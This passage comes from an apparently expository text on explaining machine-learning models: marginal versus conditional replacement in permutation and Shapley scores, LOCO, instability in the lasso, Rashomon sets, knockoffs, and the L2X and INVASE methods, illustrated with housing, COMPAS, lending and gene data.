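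This does not fully explain the ten-feature test, where x₁ and x₂ both affect the outcome and both scores rise. Hooker and Mentch add that correlated features carry a stronger signal together. The sum of x₁ and x₂ has a variance of 0.17 if they are independent, but about 0.32 with the correlation in the test, because the two tend to be high or low together. The trees therefore split more often on one or the other, and the forest fits their effect more closely than x₃'s.

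Neural networks go wrong in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the smaller problem and found that outputs varied much more between networks in the empty corners than where there was data. A single network's output can therefore swing widely in those corners without any basis in the data, and shuffling a feature adds those swings to its measured importance.

### What conditional replacement does to the scores

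Conditional replacement removes the unrealistic cases, but it also changes what the score measures. Hooker and Mentch show that a linear model's conditional scores, like its LOCO scores, depend on the variance a feature has left once the others are known. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the effect on the ten-feature test, using the true formula instead of a trained model so that extrapolation could not affect the result. At a correlation of 0.9, the score for x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.167 to about 0.033.

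That is less than the 0.042 for x₇, which has half their coefficient. If the ranking is supposed to follow the coefficients, then shuffling in a forest places x₁ too high, and conditional replacement in a perfect model places it too low. The low score is still a correct measure of how much x₁ contributes beyond what the other features provide.

The scores of x₁ and x₂ can also mislead when read together. Dropping either feature and retraining a linear model raises the error by only about 0.017, but dropping both raises it by about 0.32, the variance of their sum. Hooker and Mentch note that no combination of single-feature scores gives this joint increase. They consider removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs, then retraining, the most reliable check they know of.

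The choice can also matter for real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and ran the same forest, but it was quite unimportant when they trained a new forest after the shuffle. Someone who selected features using the first scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

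### Drawing plausible values

The analyst knows how the features depend on each other in simulated data, but has to estimate this for real data. A simple approach is to predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. A small office then gets the number of staff expected for its size plus the prediction error from another building. But this can produce values outside the feature's range, such as a negative number of staff.

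Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by working with ranks. To replace feature j, their method goes through these steps:

1. Convert every column to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the median becomes 0 and a value at the 84th percentile becomes 1.
2. Predict the converted feature j from the other converted features with a flexible regression.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual value in each row, which leaves a residual.
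4. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add each one to the prediction for its new row.
5. Convert the result back to the original scale by finding the value at the same percentile of column j.

Suppose a building's floor area is at the 84th percentile, and the regression predicts 0.9 for its staff figure on the converted scale. Adding a residual of −0.2 from another row gives a new staff figure of 0.7, or roughly the 76th percentile. The company then runs f with the staff number at that percentile, which is plausible for a building of that size. The new value always lies within the column's range because it is looked up by percentile.

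Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted columns together form a multidimensional bell curve. The proof does not cover other kinds of dependence. A yes/no column such as pregnancy, for instance, has no smooth set of percentiles to convert.

### House prices of minus 1,000

They applied the method to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records with 13 features and a house value, in thousands of dollars, as the outcome. One of their models, a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features, accounted for about 92% of the variance in the test data, more than either a neural network or a random forest.

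Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised this model's squared error by about 220. Guessing the average value for every house would give a squared error of only 84.3, the variance of the house values, so shuffling this one column made the model far less accurate than that guess. With conditional replacement, ZN's score fell to 0.72, and it went from the most important feature to a minor one. The property-tax rate (TAX) and access to main roads (RAD) became the most important features.

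Part of that fall comes from crediting a feature only with what the others do not provide. But that effect removed about 80% of the score in the ten-feature test, and here the score fell by more than 99%. The distribution of the outputs suggests that the main reason is the removal of extrapolation, because free shuffling produced a long tail of extreme values that disappeared with conditional replacement. The products in the regression make such values likely, since two features that are never both large in the data can have a very large product when shuffling combines their large values.

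Shapley values with marginal replacement failed in the same way. For one house with a market value of 8.8, the model predicted 6.0, but the Shapley value for TAX was 448. All 13 Shapley values have to add up to the prediction minus the average, about −16.5, so the other 12 must have totaled about −465. One of the model outputs used in this calculation was a house price of −1,000.

The random forest was much less affected, probably because it always predicts an average of outcomes in the training data. Its predictions can be wrong in an empty region, but they can't fall outside the range of real house prices. The neural network was somewhere in between. Shuffling and conditional replacement ranked its features in much the same order, but shuffling gave RAD a score about four times as large.

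These results make a good case against free shuffling in a model that extrapolates wildly, but they give less reason to trust the size of conditional scores. Borgonovo and colleagues also generated plausible values with a second method, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, and ZN still scored 54. Both methods are meant to respect the correlations in the data, yet one score is 75 times the other.

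### The argument for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues oppose conditional replacement on principle, and their example needs only two features. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose that X₂ always equals X₁, with both being 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The model ignores x₂. We want to explain why its output is 1 at (1, 1), compared with an average of 1/2. The expected output depends on which features are known and how the others are filled in:

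| Known features | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Under conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The feature x₂ gets 1/2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes after x₁, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/4, the same as that of x₁. Under marginal replacement, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2.

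In the energy example, x₂ could be a column that f does not use and that repeats the floor area in square feet. Conditional replacement would give x₂ half the credit for floor area.

The size of the unearned credit depends on the correlation. Rozenfeld works it out for f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. With conditional replacement, the Shapley value of x₁ is

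φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model does not use x₁, then β₁ = 0, but conditional replacement still gives φ₁ = (ρ/2)β₂x₁. Marginal replacement gives φ₁ = β₁x₁, which is zero, as it should be if the question is which features f uses.

Janzing and colleagues justify marginal replacement as an intervention on the model's inputs. Typing a new number into the staff column does not change the floor-area column. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore hold them fixed and let the rest vary as they usually do:

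E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is marginal replacement. It breaks the correlation between the kept features and the replaced ones, just as entering a number by hand would. If all the replacement values come from one row, the correlations among the replaced features remain.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who designed SHAP, defined its scores with conditional replacement in 2017 and used marginal replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think that marginal replacement gives the right scores, and that efforts to bring them closer to the conditional ones make SHAP worse.

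Their argument establishes which cases f has to run on, but not that its behaviour on those cases is worth knowing. In their example we can read the formula, so it does no harm to evaluate f at (0, 1), a point that never occurs. In the Boston regression, f does compute a price of −1,000, but knowing this doesn't help to explain a forecast of 6.0. Rozenfeld, who sides with Janzing and colleagues, calls extrapolation a practical problem caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and expects that analysts can often remedy it at least partly. That seems right for unusual buildings. It is harder to see how analysts could remedy the problem for cases such as pregnant men, because no further data could show a model the right answer.

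### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither replacement is right in general, and they support this with two experiments that have opposite results.

The first concerns people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once with marginal replacement and once with conditional replacement. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. (The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of default and the probability of repayment.) The predicted risk fell much further when they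 followed the marginal ranking. Features that were correlated with important ones could rank high in the conditional ranking even if they had little or no weight in the model, and changing those hardly affected the output.

The test's result was almost certain in advance, because the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment shows how much an applicant could lose by following the other ranking, but it measures only the bank's prediction. An applicant whose predicted risk falls may be no more likely to repay.

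For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the values of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. A biologist would want to find all 40 genes, whether or not the lasso kept them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the marginal ranking because it spread credit over correlated genes, including those the lasso had dropped.

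Chen and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and used marginal replacement. This worked about as well as conditional replacement with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while the calculations for conditional replacement took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may be easier than changing the explanation method.

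In 2023, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues found the same division with models that keep learning as new data arrive (*On Feature Removal for Explainability in Dynamic Environments*). In their artificial data, people with salaries above 75,000 receive no commission, and everyone else receives a commission of between 10,000 and 75,000. The model used both salary and commission. Commission therefore scored high with marginal replacement, but it scored low with conditional replacement because salary already gave much of the same information.

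### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed several ways of drawing plausible values for SHAP. One assumes that the features follow a multidimensional bell curve, for which there is a formula for the distribution of some features given the others. Another converts the columns to bell curves first, much as Borgonovo and colleagues later did. A third makes no such assumption and looks for similar cases in the training data. It measures how far each training row is from the case in question, using only the features that are kept, and gives the row the weight

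w = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where D is the distance. It then fills in the removed features from the rows with the most weight and takes a weighted average of f's outputs.

The number σ sets how close a row has to be to count. With a small σ, only near-identical buildings contribute to the staff figure, and there may be too few of them for a stable average. As σ grows, the rows become more equally weighted, and in the limit the method becomes marginal replacement. Similar rows also become scarce when many features are kept, because few buildings match on all of them. Aas and colleagues therefore combined the method with the bell-curve formula, using similar rows when up to three features are kept and the formula otherwise.

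In a simulation by Aas and colleagues with ten skewed and correlated features, the average error of the Shapley values was 1.182 with marginal replacement, 0.377 with the bell-curve formula, 0.307 with similar rows, and 0.199 with the combination. They measured error against the conditional Shapley values, which they define as the true ones, so marginal replacement could not have done well. Janzing and colleagues ran a similar comparison on linear models and found that marginal replacement was more accurate, but they measured error against the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is the marginal answer. Both experiments test how well a program estimates the quantity the researchers already preferred, so neither is evidence about which quantity to prefer.

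Conditional and marginal replacement can give very different explanations for real people. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, one group raised the predicted risk the most under conditional replacement but lowered it the most under marginal replacement. A bank that had to give this customer a reason would have to choose between the two explanations.

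*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues against marginal replacement without relying on a definition. Suppose the other columns of a table together reveal a person's sex, for instance because one of them records "husband" or "wife". Anyone can then rewrite a model that uses the sex column so that it works out sex from the other columns instead. The new model gives every real person the same output as before, but marginal replacement gives sex a score of zero because the model never reads the sex column.

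They tested this with census data on about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the sex column changed. The second model made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both models, with a clearly nonzero score for sex in each, because it runs a model only on realistic cases, where these two hardly differ.

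An auditor who relied on marginal scores would wrongly clear the second model of treating men and women differently. But a conditional score for sex does not prove that a model has reconstructed sex from other features. Sex would also get a conditional score in a model that used only working hours, if men and women worked different hours on average. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that body mass index got credit under conditional replacement in a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, even though body mass index was not an input. An auditor can use the conditional score to find out whether outputs vary with a sensitive feature, but needs other evidence to find out why.

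Frye and colleagues also tried to show that marginal replacement can give wrong explanations of the model itself. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A program for detecting outliers found all of these unusual cases, and they counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest level of noise and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

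This happens because marginal replacement mixes features from a case where the hidden number is 0 with features from a case where it is 1, and the mixture is itself an outlier. The method therefore compares the outlier it is supposed to explain with artificial outliers instead of ordinary cases. This is a problem even though one could argue that a large score for x₇ is not absurd, since the first five features are odd only in relation to the other 15.

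### What each choice answers and costs

For the energy model, marginal replacement measures how the forecast changes if someone enters a different staff figure and leaves the other columns alone. The same method suits a loan applicant who wants to change a decision, or an engineer looking for a fault in f. Conditional replacement measures how our expectation of the forecast changes once we learn the staff figure, which is more useful for checking whether forecasts differ between groups or for finding informative columns.

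Conditional scores partly reflect the data rather than the model. Frye and colleagues showed this by predicting whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features. For a model that predicts about as well as the data allow, conditional scores therefore show which features are informative about the outcome. The scores may be similar for another good model that uses different features.

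Marginal replacement is easy to compute, since it needs only the table and more runs of f. The risk is extrapolation, which an analyst can check for by plotting the outputs for the replaced cases beside those for the real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. If the model predicts a price of −1,000 for some houses, the scores are not worth interpreting. The check will miss errors within a believable range, like the forest's output of 0.3 where 0.1 was right.

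Conditional replacement needs a second model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the scores. It also needs an estimate for every set of features that might be kept. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, report that training a separate regression for each set has tended to be the most accurate approach, but takes too long with large neural networks. They instead used TabPFN, a network that was trained on more than 100 million artificial tables and can make predictions from a new table without further training. It gave the most accurate conditional Shapley values in most of their tests, and in the rest it was slightly less accurate than the best method but much faster. However, they tested only small numbers of features, such as eight in their simulations, so that they could evaluate every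 set.

Software tends to favor marginal replacement, which is easier to compute. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP use it by default. Packages for conditional replacement exist, but they do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for the scores. A user can therefore get a conditional score for ZN without reliably knowing how far off it might be.

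An analyst can sometimes avoid choosing between the two replacements. If the features are independent, both give the same scores. If floor area, staff and number of rooms are correlated with each other but not with anything else, the company can remove all three together. The replaced cases are then realistic under either method, but the score is for "size" as a whole and does not show which of the three columns f uses.

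It is also unclear how much the choice matters to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None made the participants' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations made them more confident.

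## Why can the best features for prediction be the wrong ones for explanation?

A company that selects features to forecast energy use wants to know which columns it can stop collecting, while someone explaining an existing model f wants to know which columns f uses. Both produce a short list of columns, often with the same software, but the correct lists can differ even when f forecasts perfectly and data are unlimited.

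### The smallest sufficient set and the set in use

For prediction, let R*(S) be the lowest expected error that any model of the chosen type can reach with only the features in S. The goal is the smallest S for which

R*(S) = R*(all features).

For explanation, the goal is the set

U(f) = {j : f(x) ≠ f(x′) for some x and x′ that differ only in feature j}.

Feature j is in U(f) if changing j alone can change the output of f. This definition depends only on f, while the condition for prediction depends on the data and the type of model and does not involve f.

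Each f has exactly one U(f), but there can be several smallest sets for prediction. Raskutti and colleagues show this with two identical columns, X₂ = X₁, an outcome equal to both, and the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁/2 + x₂/2.

Either column alone predicts the outcome perfectly, so {x₁} and {x₂} are both smallest sets. But f uses both columns, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. If x₁ and x₂ are two records of floor area, a list that names only x₁ doesn't show that a typing error in x₂ would change the forecast.

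Selecting features that predict f's output instead of the outcome does not solve this problem. In every real row, x₁ also predicts the output perfectly, so a method that uses only real rows cannot distinguish this f from a model that copies x₁ and ignores x₂. To tell them apart, an analyst has to run f on rows where the two columns differ.

### Strong relevance, weak relevance and redundancy

Kohavi and John, who proposed the wrapper, also gave the standard definitions of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about the outcome even when all the other features are known:

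P(Y | X_j, X_rest) ≠ P(Y | X_rest).

A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of the other features. A feature that adds nothing to any set, including the empty one, is irrelevant.

Whether a weakly relevant feature is redundant depends on which other features are kept. It is redundant given a set S if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what S provides. The two floor-area columns are both weakly relevant, and each is redundant given the other.

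Any set that preserves all the information about the outcome must contain every strongly relevant feature, so the only choice is among the weakly relevant ones. There may be no reason in the data to prefer one of these over another. None of these definitions involves the model f, and a poorly trained model can ignore a strongly relevant feature or use an irrelevant one, like the postcode digit that added random amounts to the forecasts.

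### Four ways to be irrelevant

For each meaning of "important" that they distinguish, Raskutti and colleagues give an exact condition for a feature j to be irrelevant. Leaving causes aside, there are four main ones:

- It is unrelated to the outcome alone: P(Y | X_j) = P(Y).
- It is uninformative given the rest: P(Y | X_j, X_rest) = P(Y | X_rest).
- It is dispensable for accuracy: R*(without j) = R*(all features).
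- It is unused by the function, or globally irrelevant to f: f(x) = g(x_rest) for some function g and all x.

A feature is uninformative given the rest exactly when it is not strongly relevant, and it is unused exactly when it is outside U(f). A feature can be uninformative given the rest and still be used, as with the duplicate columns, where each is uninformative given the other but f uses both.

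A model may also need a feature that adds no information. The floor area of a square building adds nothing once the side length is known, but a linear model still needs it. A feature that contains all the information can even be useless to such a model. Let x₁ be how far the outdoor temperature is above or below a comfortable level, scaled so that all values from −1 to 1 are equally likely. Suppose that energy use equals x₁², because cold days need heating and hot days need cooling, and that the table also has a column x₂ = x₁². Without x₂, the best straight line is flat, because energy use rises equally on both sides, so the model forecasts the average of 1/3 every day. Its expected squared error is 4/45, or about 0.089, the same as with no features. With x₂, a linear model makes no errors and doesn't need x₁.

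A feature can also be informative but unnecessary for prediction. Suppose that irregular opening hours make a building's energy use less predictable without changing its average. The hours are informative because knowing them changes the probabilities of high and low energy use. But the average is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, and it is the same whatever the hours, so a company that judges forecasts by squared error doesn't need them.

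Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, a rule called XOR. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict the light unless the position of the other is also known. A filter that ranks features by their correlation with the outcome would therefore discard both switches. A wrapper that starts with no features and adds them one at a time may stop immediately, because neither switch improves prediction by itself. A wrapper that starts with all the features and removes them one at a time would keep both.

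Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores can reveal a pattern only if the learning algorithm finds it. Raskutti and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three XOR-like pairs among 18 features. LOCO should have detected the pairs, since removing any of the six features makes the best possible model worse. But the boosted trees they trained did not learn the pairs well enough for the scores to reveal them.

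The examples give different patterns of answers:

| Feature | Related to the outcome alone? | Informative given the rest? | Needed for accuracy? | Used by f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two identical columns, when f averages them | yes | no | no | yes |
| x₂ = x₁², with linear models only | yes | no | yes | yes |
| One of two switches, when f computes XOR | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Irregular hours, when f forecasts the average | yes | yes | no | no |
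| Postcode digit in a badly trained f | no | no | no | yes |

Raskutti and colleagues also prove when some of the answers must be the same. The uninformative features are exactly the dispensable ones if the type of model can represent the true probabilities and only those probabilities minimize the error measure. The uninformative features are also exactly the unused ones, at least on inputs that can occur, if f is sufficiently smooth and gives the outcome exactly, and the other features never determine any one feature's value. If the features are independent, a feature that is uninformative given the rest is also unrelated to the outcome when considered alone. The reverse does not hold, and XOR is a counterexample.

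These conditions are hard to meet for real buildings, whose energy use is noisy. Noise isn't a problem when selecting features to predict f's output, because f's inputs determine its output exactly. The remaining problem is usually redundancy, and a table that records a building's size in several ways has a lot of it.

### Retraining compares two models

LOCO tests whether a feature is dispensable, not whether f uses it, so it gives both duplicate columns a score of zero whether the company's model is x₁, x₂ or x₁/2 + x₂/2. Permutation importance distinguishes the three models. If the columns have a variance of 1, it gives x₁ a score of 2 in the first model, 0 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

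In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use the term "algorithm reliance" for what retraining measures, because the original and retrained models share only the algorithm that trained them.

Fisher and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they trained a model to reproduce its violence scores for 500 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from their age, race, sex, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. They tested the model on another 2,873 defendants. Shuffling race and sex together raised the model's error by 9%, but a model trained without them had 6% less error than the original. Fisher and colleagues describe the two measures as roughly in agreement, and both differences are small. But an auditor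 who saw only the retraining result might conclude that the original model did not use race or sex.

LOCO can miss useful features that have near-duplicates. Raskutti and colleagues simulated three pairs of almost identical features, with an outcome that depended on the average of each pair, and added 12 noise features. LOCO's scores for the six useful features were about as small as those for the noise features. Permutation importance, which they applied to the true function, gave high scores to both features in each pair.

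### How the lasso chooses between near-duplicates

For n cases, the lasso, which Chen and colleagues fitted to the gene data, chooses the coefficients b_j that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (y − Σ b_j x_j)² + λ Σ |b_j|.

The lasso penalizes the size of every coefficient, with strength λ, and so sets many of them to exactly zero. If two columns are identical, the forecasts depend only on the sum of their coefficients, b₁ + b₂, and so does the penalty as long as neither coefficient is negative. Coefficients of 0.7 and 0, 0 and 0.7, or 0.35 and 0.35 are therefore equally good, and which pair the lasso returns depends on details of the software.

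If the columns are nearly identical, a tiny difference in the data decides. Suppose that floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.99, that all columns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that λ is 0.1. In one sample, energy use has a correlation of 0.81 with floor area and 0.80 with rooms. The lasso gives floor area a coefficient of 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71. The part of energy use that this leaves unexplained has a covariance with rooms of

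0.80 − 0.99 × 0.71 ≈ 0.097.

A column enters the model only if this number exceeds λ, so rooms gets a coefficient of zero. In a sample where the two correlations are swapped, rooms gets 0.71 and floor area gets zero. With 100 buildings, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.01 between the two correlations. The forecasts hardly change, but the explanation "energy use depends on floor area" becomes "energy use depends on the number of rooms".

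Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, found this kind of instability in real data. They used 150 characteristics of 51,808 owner-occupied American homes to predict the logarithm of each home's value. After choosing λ on a random tenth of the homes, they divided the whole dataset into ten parts and fitted a separate lasso to each with the same λ. Each lasso left out more than half of the characteristics, but the omitted ones varied so much between models that there were few stable patterns. The ten models were still about equally accurate. Because λ was fixed, the differences between them came from the samples, not the tuning.

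In another lasso fit to the same survey, the number of dining rooms had a coefficient of zero. Mullainathan and Spiess warn against concluding that dining rooms do not matter for house prices, since the lasso could have used them if fit to a different sample. An ordinary regression would at least give large standard errors to variables that can replace one another, but the lasso gives no such sign that its zeros are uncertain. Under certain conditions, the lasso finds the right variables given enough data, but these conditions require that no irrelevant variable be even moderately related to the relevant ones. That is unrealistic for houses, where almost everything is related to size.

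The same list does explain the fitted model, because the features with nonzero coefficients are exactly the ones this f uses. The list reliably shows which features will change f's output, even though it is an unreliable guide to the housing market.

### Stable sets and correct sets

One way to check a selection is to repeat it on slightly different data. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, did this with artificial data, where they knew which features determined the outcome. They drew 100 samples with replacement from each dataset, scored the features with methods that use Shapley values, and selected as many top-scoring features as there were relevant ones.

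One dataset had 20,000 cases and six relevant features, with 100 cases of the rarer of its two classes per feature. Boosted trees separated the classes perfectly in tests, but the three selection methods rarely, if ever, found the right six features. With 200 cases of the rarer class per feature, two of the methods chose the correct set most of the time. The third, which ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values, still rarely did.

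A feature set that this test counts as wrong may still describe the model correctly. Wallsberger and colleagues compared each set with the features that determined the outcome, but the trees could have predicted well from substitutes for those features. The test therefore shows that perfect accuracy is poor evidence that a selected set contains the features that determine the outcome.

Stability is also weak evidence that a method has found the correct features, because a method can make the same mistake every time. On a smaller dataset with 53 features, a greedy search with logistic regression had a stability score of 0.88, where 1 means choosing the same set every time. This was the highest score of the four methods tested, but none of them consistently found the correct set. Instability does show that the data are not enough to determine which features to choose.

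### Importance across all good models

If many models predict about equally well, an analyst can ask how much any of them relies on a feature. Fisher and colleagues measure reliance as a ratio:

reliance of f on j = error with feature j shuffled / error with the original data.

A reliance of 1 means shuffling a feature does not increase the error, and a reliance of 2 means shuffling doubles it. They then take all models of a chosen type whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. They call this set a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

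The duplicate columns show how wide the range can be. Suppose that X₁ = X₂ with a variance of 1, that the outcome is X₁ plus noise with a variance of 1/2, and that the candidate models are

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, with a between 0 and 1.

All these models make the same forecasts for real buildings, with an expected squared error of 1/2. Shuffling x₁ adds 2a² to that error, so the reliance on x₁ is 1 + 4a². It is 1 when a = 0, 2 when a = 1/2 and 5 when a = 1. From the range of 1 to 5, the company can see that it can do without x₁, but that an equally good model may depend on it heavily.

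If the top of the range is close to 1, the company can drop the column with little loss of accuracy, whichever model of this type it later uses. If the bottom is well above 1, every good model of this type relies on the column. If the range is wide, a model's accuracy doesn't show how much it relies on the feature, so finding out for a particular f requires testing that f.

Fisher and colleagues could not run COMPAS to test it this way, so they used the range to draw conclusions about it. They considered all models of a flexible type whose error in reproducing the scores was within about 10% of the reference model's. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and the felony charge from 1.77 to 3.61. The researchers concluded that race and sex play between no role and a modest one in the scores, and matter less than the other three features.

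That conclusion assumes that at least one of these good imitations relies on race and sex, or on substitutes for them missing from the data, as much as COMPAS does. No one can check this without access to COMPAS. The range starts at 1.00, which means that at least one good imitation does not need race or sex at all, so the analysis limits how much COMPAS may rely on them but does not show whether it relies on them at all.

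Fisher and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when the chosen type of model is wrong. They fitted straight lines to increasingly curved relationships and checked how often their confidence intervals contained the true function's reliance on a feature. Under moderate curvature, intervals from the range of good models remained reliable, while intervals from single fitted models had begun to fail. The intervals from the range were typically two to four times as wide, however. With stronger curvature both kinds failed, and more data generally made the errors worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer. The method was also hard to apply to complex models. In 2018, they could compute the range for linear and kernel models, but not for neural networks.

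### What knockoffs guarantee

Knockoffs, the artificial copies of features that Borgonovo and colleagues used to generate plausible values, come from a method for selecting features with a controlled rate of mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Make an artificial copy of every column without using the outcome. Swapping any columns with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
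2. Train a model, such as a lasso, on the original columns and the copies together, and give each one a score.
3. For each feature j, calculate W_j, the score of the original minus the score of its copy.
4. Select every feature with W_j of at least t, where t is the smallest positive number for which (1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) is at most q.

A feature that is uninformative given the rest is no more useful to the model than its copy, so its W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore estimate how many of the large positive values are due to luck by counting the large negative ones. If 30 features have a W_j of at least t and two have a W_j of −t or less, the ratio is (2 + 1)/30, which is acceptable for q = 10%.

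As Raskutti and colleagues explain, this guarantees that the expected share of selected features that are uninformative given the other features is at most q. The guarantee holds for any number of cases, even if the model in the second step is wrong. But the copies must be valid, and valid copies are hard to make without knowing how the features depend on one another.

The guarantee holds on average over repeated datasets, so a particular list may contain a larger share of mistakes. The copies are drawn at random, so a second run on the same data may select different features. The method may also miss some or all of the informative features. The top of the ratio is at least 1, so with q = 10% the method has to select at least ten features or none. If only five columns of the energy table are informative, it will usually return an empty list.

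If floor area appears twice in the table, neither column adds information once the other is known, so selecting either counts as a mistake even if floor area is the best predictor of energy use. When a substitute is close but not identical, knockoffs can distinguish it from the feature that matters. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three features, each with a highly correlated substitute that added no further information about it. Ranking by correlation gave the substitutes high scores, while knockoffs pushed their scores towards zero, and the effect was clearer with more data.

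None of this describes an existing f, because the second step uses a new model that also has the copies as inputs. This distinction mattered when Raskutti and colleagues compared twelve ways of scoring features in cancer data. They trained a random forest to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular breast tumours using 300 molecular measurements. The forest's output changed sharply with the protein beta-catenin. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up how fast the output changes as the features move from a baseline to their actual values, accordingly gave beta-catenin a high score, but knockoffs gave no evidence that it was informative given the other measurements. Knockoffs and the lasso both scored one microRNA highly, even though the forest's average output hardly changed with it.

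Some of this disagreement may be estimation error, since there were only 461 tumours and most measurements were strongly correlated with at least one other. But the two kinds of score would suit different users even with unlimited data. Someone checking how this forest classifies tumours needs to know about beta-catenin, while a biologist looking for a measurement that adds information missing from the other 299 would do better to start with the microRNA.

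## Can a few selected features explain a single prediction?

Take again the energy model f, which uses the number of staff only for buildings above 1,000 square metres. Suppose it forecasts 50 megawatt-hours for any building up to that size, and 50 plus 2 per staff member for larger ones. A 200-square-metre branch office with 10 staff then gets a forecast of 50, and a 5,000-square-metre warehouse with 10 staff gets 70.

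Instance-wise selection explains each case x with its own list of features, the smallest set S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x),

If y is the output of f, the left-hand side describes f's outputs across all cases that share the values in S, which amounts to conditional replacement. Every building of 200 square metres gets a forecast of 50, so S = {floor area} for the branch office. For the warehouse, S contains both columns because other buildings of its size have different numbers of staff.

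Finding S exactly would require checking up to 2^d sets of features for every case and estimating p(y | x_S) for each set. L2X and INVASE instead train a neural network to choose the set.

### The selector and the predictor

L2X is the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain*. It trains two networks together:

1. The selector reads all the features of a case and gives each one a score.
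2. It picks k features, favouring those with high scores. The user sets k.
3. The method replaces every other feature with zero.
4. The predictor reads the result and gives a probability for each possible output.
5. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the output that f actually gave.

A small change in a feature's score usually doesn't change which features are picked, so it gives the training algorithm no information about how to adjust the selector. L2X therefore multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 during training instead of keeping or deleting it. After training, the selector explains a new case in a single pass by listing the k features with the highest scores, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of runs of f for each case.

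With L2X, every case gets the same number of features. Yoon (2019), in *INVASE*, lets the number vary. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, and training maximises the average of

log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|,

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct answer, |S| is the number of features kept, and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.1, another feature is worth keeping only if it multiplies that probability by at least e^0.1, an increase of about 10%. INVASE also has a third network, which provides a baseline that makes training steadier.

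### How one pixel can give away a digit

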